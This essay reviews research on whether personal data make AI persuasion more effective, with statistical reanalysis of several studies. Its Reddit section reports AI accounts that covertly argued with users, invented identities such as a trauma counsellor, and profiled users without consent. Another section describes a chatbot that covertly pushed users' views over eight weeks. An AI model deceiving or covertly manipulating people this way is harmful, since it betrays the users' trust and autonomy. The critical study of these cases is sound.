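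People who thought they were debating an AI had 37.4% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view (interval 3.0% to 83.3%), though Salvi and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. The belief itself may make a difference. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view, and more willing to seek more information about it, when they thought the message came from an AI.

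For personalization, awareness matters only if people recognize the tailored AI more or less often than the generic one, or if knowing they are talking to an AI changes how well tailoring works. A difference in recognition can't explain much of the gain in the debates. Three in four people recognized GPT-4 overall, so the gap would be largest if everyone recognized the version with personal data and half recognized the version without it. Even if awareness caused the whole 37.4% difference, that gap would produce an odds ratio of only about 1.17, compared with the 1.49 to be explained.

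Recognizing the AI can't explain the loss in the message experiment either. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people were 3 percentage points more likely to attribute a message to an AI when it was tailored than when it was generic (P = 0.012), even though GPT-4 had instructions to pass as human in both cases. Even if recognizing the AI eliminated a message's entire effect of about 6 points, that difference would reduce the tailored messages' average effect by less than 0.2 points.

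Matz and colleagues tested the second possibility in Study 1b. They told one group nothing about who had written the iPhone ads, a second group that GPT-3 had written them, and a third that GPT-3 had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed how well people's personalities predicted the ads they preferred. But each group had only about 157 people, so the researchers would probably have missed the change even if disclosure had halved the effect. The study also measured preferences between ads, not opinions.

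Labels don't seem to change the persuasiveness of generic messages much. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from AI or from a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. People might well react differently to a label saying that a message was written using their age and religion.

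### When nobody has to read the message

Persuasion takes two steps, which *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls "receive" and "accept". A person has to come across the argument and pay attention to it before it can change her mind. Paid surveys mostly skip the first step. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure.

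This affects the personalization gain as well as the overall level of persuasion, because tailoring may help to get a message read:

average effect = share of people who read the message × effect on those who read it

Suppose a generic and a tailored appeal for the carbon tax each move their readers by 6 points, but 10% of people read the generic one and 12% read the tailored one. Averaged over everyone, including those who don't read it, the generic appeal moves people by 0.60 points and the tailored one by 0.72, which is 20% more. A paid survey in which everyone reads to the end would find no difference. Tailoring could also make an appeal less persuasive on average if people find it creepy and stop reading.

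Some American campaigns now use AI to text voters. In *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If those conversations worked as well as the British ones, the average effect would be 0.11 points per text, and personal data would add 0.005 points. The firm would gain as much by raising the share of texts that start a conversation from 1.17% to 1.22%. A campaign like this may therefore benefit more from using personal data to write the first text than from using it to persuade people once they reply.

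Vector also trains its AI to deep canvass, the strategy that did worst in the British conversations. Deep canvassing may do better with voters who can stop replying at any time, since they might stay longer if they feel listened to.

### The Reddit experiment

A team at the University of Zurich compared generic and personalized AI arguments among people who did not know they were in an experiment. Users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers had AI-run accounts reply to 1,061 posts there.

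The team's only results are in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished extended abstract written while the experiment was still running. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalized replies, another model also read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas. For all three kinds, the AI drafted 16 replies, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the comments.

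| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with inferred personal data | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI without it | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized replies did best, but they beat the generic ones by only about two deltas, which corresponds to 9% higher odds. If the posts were split about evenly between the three conditions, the interval runs from 39% lower to 94% higher. That range includes both the 49% from the GPT-4 debates and the roughly 3% implied by the British study, so we can't tell from this experiment which is closer to the truth, even if we ignore the difference between awarding a delta and changing a rating.

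The comparison has other problems. The researchers discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If an uncomfortably personal reply made some users delete their posts, the two groups were no longer comparable, despite random assignment. The generic AI was also given each user's opinion and reasons, which the British study counted as personalization, so the test measures only the effect of adding guessed demographics.

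The human baseline isn't a fair benchmark either. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* described bots claiming to be, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor. An invented life story could earn a delta that the argument alone would not. If the personalized bots invented identities to suit their readers more often than the generic ones did, that could also distort the comparison between the two. Reddit later authorized the release of the AI comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyzes the identities and claims to authority in them.

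Nobody had asked the users for consent. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and said it had broken their rules against bots and undisclosed AI comments, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The moderators complained to the university and asked the researchers not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers replied that an ethics committee had approved the work and that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by the approval, though the principal investigator received a warning.

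The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the team then scrapped the study. Its interim figures have not been peer reviewed, and they shouldn't change estimates of the personalization gain by much. The claim that users never suspected the bots is also doubtful, because Reddit says it had detected many of the accounts.

### Field tests without a personalized group

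*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

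All these people came from the same experiment, so the difference can't be due to the participants and shows how much the setting can matter. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion measured in studies has not shown up outside them.

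Kalla didn't compare chatbots with and without personal data. If the gain from personalization shrank as much as persuasion did, the British gain of 0.43 points would fall to about 0.04. It might shrink less, because a chatbot that has to wait for an opening could use personal data to recognize one.

Commercial chatbots already personalize political answers without anyone telling them to persuade. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. In the preliminary results, reported in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Two AI judges rated the slant, and the study did not measure whether the answers changed users' minds. Answers that lean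 toward a voter's existing views might make her more certain of them. The experiments by Argyle's team and Kalla were not set up to detect this, since both had AI argue against what people already believed.

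## How much of the disagreement comes from chance and from reporting?

If Salvi and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 debates with 900 new people and changed nothing else, they would get a figure other than 81.2%. Some people are easier to persuade than others, and random assignment rarely divides them perfectly evenly between groups. The smaller the groups, the more chance affects the result. So part of the gap between a gain of about 6 percentage points in the debates and 0.43 in the large British study may come from chance rather than from differences in topics, data or formats.

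### Three gains with their margins of error

We need an interval around each gain to judge how much chance could contribute. Hackenburg and colleagues published one for the British study. We can approximate the intervals for the debates and for Hackenburg and Margetts's message experiment from the P values.

The calculation uses the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when only chance separates them. Every P value corresponds to a number of standard errors, *z*, between the estimate and zero. A P value of 0.05, for example, corresponds to 1.96 standard errors. So:

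- standard error = size of the gain / *z*
- 95% interval = gain ± 1.96 × standard error

In the message experiment, tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones (P = 0.226). That P value corresponds to a *z* of 1.21, so the standard error is 1.37/1.21, or 1.13 points. In the debates, the comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data had a P value of 0.04. That corresponds to a *z* of 2.05, so the standard error is about 2.9 points.

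| Experiment | Gain from personal data | *z* | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 debates | 6 points | 2.05 | 2.92 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| GPT-4 messages | −1.37 points | 1.21 | 1.13 | −3.6 to 0.9 |
| British conversations | 0.43 points | 4.01 | 0.107 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

All three intervals include a gain of half a point, so the debate data are compatible with a gain as small as the British one.

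The interval for the debates is the roughest of the three because it depends on converting odds to points and applies a P value from the odds model to a figure in points. On the odds scale, which needs no conversion, the gain is 49%, with an interval from 2% to 117%. The British gain corresponds to roughly 3% higher odds, just inside that interval.

A cruder check uses the standard deviation of opinion changes in the 2024 working paper by Salvi and colleagues, which was about 1.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale. With 150 people in each group, the standard error would be 1.2 × √(2/150) = 0.14 points, or 3.5 percentage points, and the interval would run from −0.8 to 12.8 percentage points. This interval is wider because the method doesn't adjust for people's starting ratings, which help predict their final ratings.

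### Could chance alone produce these results?

Intervals can overlap even when the results differ by more than chance would normally produce. A test based on Cochran's *Q* checks for this. It starts from the average of the three gains, giving each a weight of one divided by its squared standard error. The British study has so much more weight than the others that the average is 0.42, almost exactly its own result. The test then adds up the squared distances from that average, measured in standard errors:

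*Q* = sum of [(gain − average gain) / standard error]²

| Experiment | Distance from the average, in standard errors | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 debates | (6 − 0.42) / 2.92 = 1.91 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 messages | (−1.37 − 0.42) / 1.13 = −1.58 | 2.51 |
| British conversations | (0.43 − 0.42) / 0.107 = 0.08 | 0.01 |
| *Q* | | 6.17 |

If all three experiments were measuring the same true gain, *Q* would average 2, one less than the number of experiments. It would be 6.17 or higher about 4.6% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold, so the test barely rejects the idea that chance alone explains the differences between the results.

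Small changes move this result across the threshold. If we convert the debate result to 3.5 points, the lowest figure the raw averages allow, instead of 6, the P value is 0.056. At 9 points, the highest, it is 0.042. With the cruder standard error of 3.5 points, it is 0.08. Adding the 33-person debates by Timm and colleagues, where personalization did about 5 points worse, gives 0.07. If we also add the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, where personalization gained 9.5 points, the P value falls to 0.02. The test depends too much on which small studies we include to settle the question.

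The test also doesn't show which results conflict. The debates differ from the British study by 5.6 points (P = 0.06), and the messages differ from it by 1.8 points (P = 0.11). The debates and the messages, which both used GPT-4, differ most from each other, by 7.4 points (P = 0.02), but the largest of three differences will often look impressive by chance.

The calculation also depends on what we count as chance. In the message experiment, averaging the differences between tailored and generic messages on the four issues, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a loss from tailoring of about 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.6 and a P value of about 0.04. The overall P value that Hackenburg and Margetts published, 0.226, implies a standard error almost twice as large, probably because it allows the effect of tailoring to vary from issue to issue.

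The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about political issues in general, because four other issues would have given a different average. With the smaller standard error, *Q* rises to about 11 and its P value falls to 0.004. So chance plausibly explains the disagreement only if it includes which issues the researchers picked as well as which people they recruited.

If the true gain in the debates were 0.43 points, an equally precise experiment would estimate a gain of 6 points or more only about 3% of the time. Chance could explain much of the gap, but the data would fit more easily if the true gain in the debates were moderately larger than 0.43 points and chance also raised the estimate.

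### What a small experiment can detect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether personal data add 0.43 points. She wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if they do, which statisticians call 80% power. She needs this many people with a personalized AI, and the same number with a generic one:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gain²

SD is the standard deviation of people's attitudes, in points. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 20 points, she needs 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 0.185, or about 34,000 people per group.

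The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, but the published results support it. If the message experiment divided participants equally among the issues, about 1,370 people per issue read a tailored message and 340 read a generic one. The P values for digital privacy, NATO and renewable energy then imply standard deviations of 20, 22 and 18 points.

Researchers can reduce the spread by asking for opinions beforehand and adjusting for them. The interval in the British study implies a standard deviation of about 16 points, which would lower the number of people needed per group to about 22,000. Opinion changes in the debates had a standard deviation of about 30 points, partly because a five-point scale only lets people move in steps of 25 percentage points. A researcher who relied on those raw changes would need more than 75,000 people per group.

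Hackenburg and colleagues analysed more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, roughly half of them personalized. That gave them about a 98% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment that size has a standard error of 20 × √(2/150) = 2.3 points, so only gains or losses of more than 4.5 points are significant. If the true gain is 0.43 points, any significant positive estimate will be at least ten times the true gain.

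In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn that statistically significant results from small, noisy studies can often mislead. They recommend that researchers assume a plausible true effect and calculate two quantities. The exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error, is the factor by which a significant estimate is likely to overstate that effect. The type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In one of their examples, significant estimates are on average 9.7 times too large, and 24% have the wrong sign.

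The standard error for the debates is 2.92 points, so an estimate has to exceed 5.7 points to be significant. The converted result of 6 points is just above that.

| Assumed true gain | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 points | 5% | 6.8 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 11% | 7.1 points | 3.5 |
| 4 points | 28% | 7.5 points | 1.9 |
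| 6 points | 54% | 8.2 points | 1.4 |

The average significant estimate hardly changes between the rows, although the true gain increases 14-fold. We would therefore expect a significant result to be about 6 points whether the true gain is tiny or large. In the top row, about a third of the significant results would also have the wrong sign, so personal data would appear to make GPT-4 less persuasive.

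We don't know which row of the table applies, so the table doesn't prove that the debate result is exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin say the method's largest challenge is finding a realistic effect size from outside information. The British result is the most precise outside information we have, but the generic AI in that study could learn people's concerns as they talked, which may have reduced the gain from personalization. A true gain of 2 to 4 points in the debates is also plausible, and would make the estimate of 6 points 1.5 to 3 times the true gain.

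Exaggeration on this scale also requires statistically significant results to get more attention than others. That isn't entirely true here, since Hackenburg and Margetts published null results, as did Argyle and colleagues. But the debate study might well have attracted less interest if personal data had given GPT-4 no detectable advantage.

### What the researchers planned and what they highlighted

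Researchers can also get an impressive result by trying several analyses and reporting the best one. Preregistration makes this harder, because readers can compare the published analysis with the plan. Salvi and colleagues preregistered their debate study and reported where they departed from the plan.

The researchers had planned nine conditions, combining three types of opponent (a human, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with personal data) with three groups of topics. They had said they might also add humans with personal data on some of the topics if they had the resources. They ended up adding this group on all the topics, with as many debates as the others, and described the experiment as having twelve conditions. They also ran their originally planned analysis and got consistent results.

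This departure probably did not create the gain from personalization. The new group contained only debates between humans, so it could affect the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 only slightly, through the adjustment for starting ratings. The departure matters more for claims about how well humans use personal data.

Salvi and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many people they needed, but note that their sample is similar in size to those in earlier publications. Matching earlier sample sizes is common, but it does not ensure that an experiment can detect a small gain.

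The working paper also came out before all the debates had been collected. This can be a problem if researchers check the results and stop collecting data once they become significant. But the 40 missing debates all belonged to the group of humans with personal data. Both GPT-4 groups already had their 150 debates, exactly five for each of the 30 topics, which suggests a fixed target. The P value for the gain from personal data was 0.04 in both versions.

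Salvi and colleagues' abstract changed more between 2024 and 2025 than their results did. The 2024 abstract gave the headline figure and then reported that GPT-4 without personal data had a smaller, non-significant lead over humans, so readers could tell that personal data didn't account for the whole figure. The 2025 abstract omits the second result. The article's main text gives a P value for the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 but not the size of the difference. It describes personalized GPT-4 as having "strongly" outperformed the other version, even though the interval for the difference starts at 2% higher odds.

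The British abstract gives the opposite impression. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues write that training and prompting methods made AI more persuasive by "as much as 51% and 27% respectively", and that personalization matters less, but they give no figure for personalization. The average gain from personal data would be about 5% as a relative increase. The 51% is a maximum, so it isn't directly comparable with an average, but personalization still matters less when averages are compared with averages.

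### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a useful one. Hackenburg and Margetts accurately write in their abstract that the impact of microtargeted messages was "not statistically different" from that of generic ones. In the title of their first figure, they make the stronger claim that microtargeting "does not enhance" GPT-4's persuasive influence. But their interval includes gains of up to 0.9 points, twice the British gain. If the true gain were 0.43 points, an experiment as precise as theirs would miss it about 93% of the time.

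But a null result can still tell us how large an effect is plausible. The generic messages moved people by 6.20 points, and the upper limit of the interval for the added effect of tailoring was 0.9 points, so tailoring probably didn't increase the messages' effect by more than about 15%. This supports the researchers' more cautious conclusion that personalizing messages in this way was unlikely to make them dramatically more persuasive.

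The same mistake can make two persuaders look equal. Salvi and colleagues write that GPT-4 without personal data was "on par" with humans because the difference between them was not statistically significant, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two things have nearly the same effect. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If that difference is 2 points, the data from the message experiment rule out a gain of that size but not a loss of that size. The data are therefore evidence against a substantial benefit from tailoring, but they don't establish that tailoring makes no difference.

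In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse arguments, made it more persuasive. The difference was not significant, and they note that they would need an equivalence test or a similar method to conclude that there was no benefit. Yet their abstract states that preference optimization "provided no additional benefit". Their estimate was 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval of about −0.18 to 0.24, so a small benefit is still possible.

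### How 81.2% became the effect of personalization

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with access to personal data to humans without it. Other researchers omit some of these details when they repeat the figure. Dalmiere and colleagues restate it in four different ways in one article.

| Part of the article | What personalization supposedly does | What the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who has no data | Attributes the switch from human to AI to personalization |
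| Sample-size calculation | Raises the probability of persuasion by 81.2% | Turns odds into a probability |
| Procedure | Raises the odds by 81.2% compared with a persuader who has no data | Leaves out that the other persuader was human |
| Discussion | Increases persuasiveness by over 80% | Turns odds into persuasiveness |

These changes substantially affect the size of the claim. If a generic AI persuaded 50% of people, an 81.2% higher probability would mean that a personalized one persuaded about 91%. If the odds were 81.2% higher, it would persuade 64%. If they were 49% higher, which is the actual difference between the personalized and generic versions of GPT-4, it would persuade 60%.

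Dalmiere and colleagues also used the figure to decide how many people to recruit. They converted the odds ratio of 1.81 into a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, using a standard formula:

*d* = ln(1.81) × √3 / π = 0.33

They calculated from this that they needed 731 people, or about 146 in each of five groups. An odds ratio of 1.49 would have converted to 0.22 standard deviations, and they would have needed about 1,600 people. Neither ratio was a good basis for choosing the sample size, because they wanted to compare training methods for AI and the debates didn't test any. But the example shows how an inflated effect in one study can make the next study too small.

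They chose their ten topics similarly, picking those where people in the debates had changed their opinions most often. Only about 25 people in the main analysis debated each topic, so some of the ten probably stood out by luck. In the new experiment, average opinions barely moved on two of them, the effects of social media and the pay of public officials.

Finally, Dalmiere and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the 80% benefit, because texts from personalized GPT-4 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. But their experiment didn't test that benefit. All the AI-written texts used personal data, so there was no generic GPT-4 or human persuader to compare with. Participants also read short texts instead of debating. The null result is a reason to doubt how persuasive those particular texts were, but it isn't evidence about the value of personal data.

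Dalmiere and colleagues also write that recent literature has established a consensus on the decisive role of personalization, but they cite only the debates as support. In their introduction, they describe the British experiments with 76,977 participations but leave out the finding that personalization added little.

Other articles contain milder versions of the problem. Meguellati and colleagues write that personalized GPT-4 beat a human in about two-thirds of trials, and that this highlights "the potency of personalization in dialogue", but part of that advantage came from GPT-4 itself rather than personalization. They also say that Argyle and colleagues found modest gains from personalization over a generic message. That team found no clear gain, so the description can make a null result look like weak support.

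In their working paper, Salvi and colleagues also misdescribe earlier research. They say the political ads tested by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky were slightly more persuasive than "generic ones", but that experiment tested only ads that suited a reader's personality more or less well and included no generic ads.

None of this changes what the experiments measured, but it makes them seem to disagree more than they do.

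### What can meta-analyses say?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, so chance variation in any one of them should matter less. The December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues helps little here because only one of its studies, the GPT-4 debates, included personalization.

Other experiments existed, but Hölbling and colleagues wanted to compare AI with humans, so they included only studies that did so directly. This rule excludes experiments that compare a personalized AI with a generic one, such as the message experiment and the British study. A meta-analysis of the personalization gain would need almost the opposite rule. Hölbling and colleagues list personalization first among their three directions for future research.

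They narrowed 112 records down to seven studies, and lost four because the articles lacked the necessary statistics and their authors didn't supply enough of them on request. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies with 20,184 participants and also found almost no average difference between AI and humans, so that conclusion didn't depend on the exact selection.

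Meta-analyses can also reproduce a bias in the literature. If researchers or journals tend to publish only significant results, small studies will appear mainly when chance has made their effects large. Hölbling and colleagues tested for this bias. Egger's test, which checks whether studies' results are related to their precision, found a relationship (P = 0.018). The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds them, added none. The researchers concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, but it might be better described as unclear, because the tests conflict and there are only 12 estimates.

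We can apply the same reasoning informally to the personalization gain. If journals and researchers were hiding disappointing results, the smallest experiments would mostly show large gains. The virtual-reality experiment, with 24 people, shows a gain of 9.5 points, but the debates with 33 people show a loss of about 5. We would expect chance to produce small experiments with results on both sides of zero, though five experiments are far too few to rule out publication bias.

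Evidence on personalized advertising in general is more positive. The advertising industry body ARF summarizes a meta-analysis of 53 experiments in which personalized ads improved attitudes and intentions more on average than non-personalized ones, apparently because people found them more relevant. ARF calls personalization a "low-risk, high-reward strategy when done well", but its summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so the average gain could be half a point or 6 points. The summary also doesn't describe the ads as AI-written, so the result may be better evidence of whether people differ in what appeals to them than of how well an AI can use those differences.

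We can combine the three gains from the start of this section in a very small meta-analysis, but the uncertainty depends heavily on the method. If we assume that every experiment measured the same true gain, the average is 0.42 points, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.63. If we allow the true gain to differ between experiments, which is more realistic given their designs, the British study loses most of its extra weight, and the average is 0.45 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.6. The British study measured the gain precisely for its own conversations, but three results are too few to predict the gain in a new experiment.
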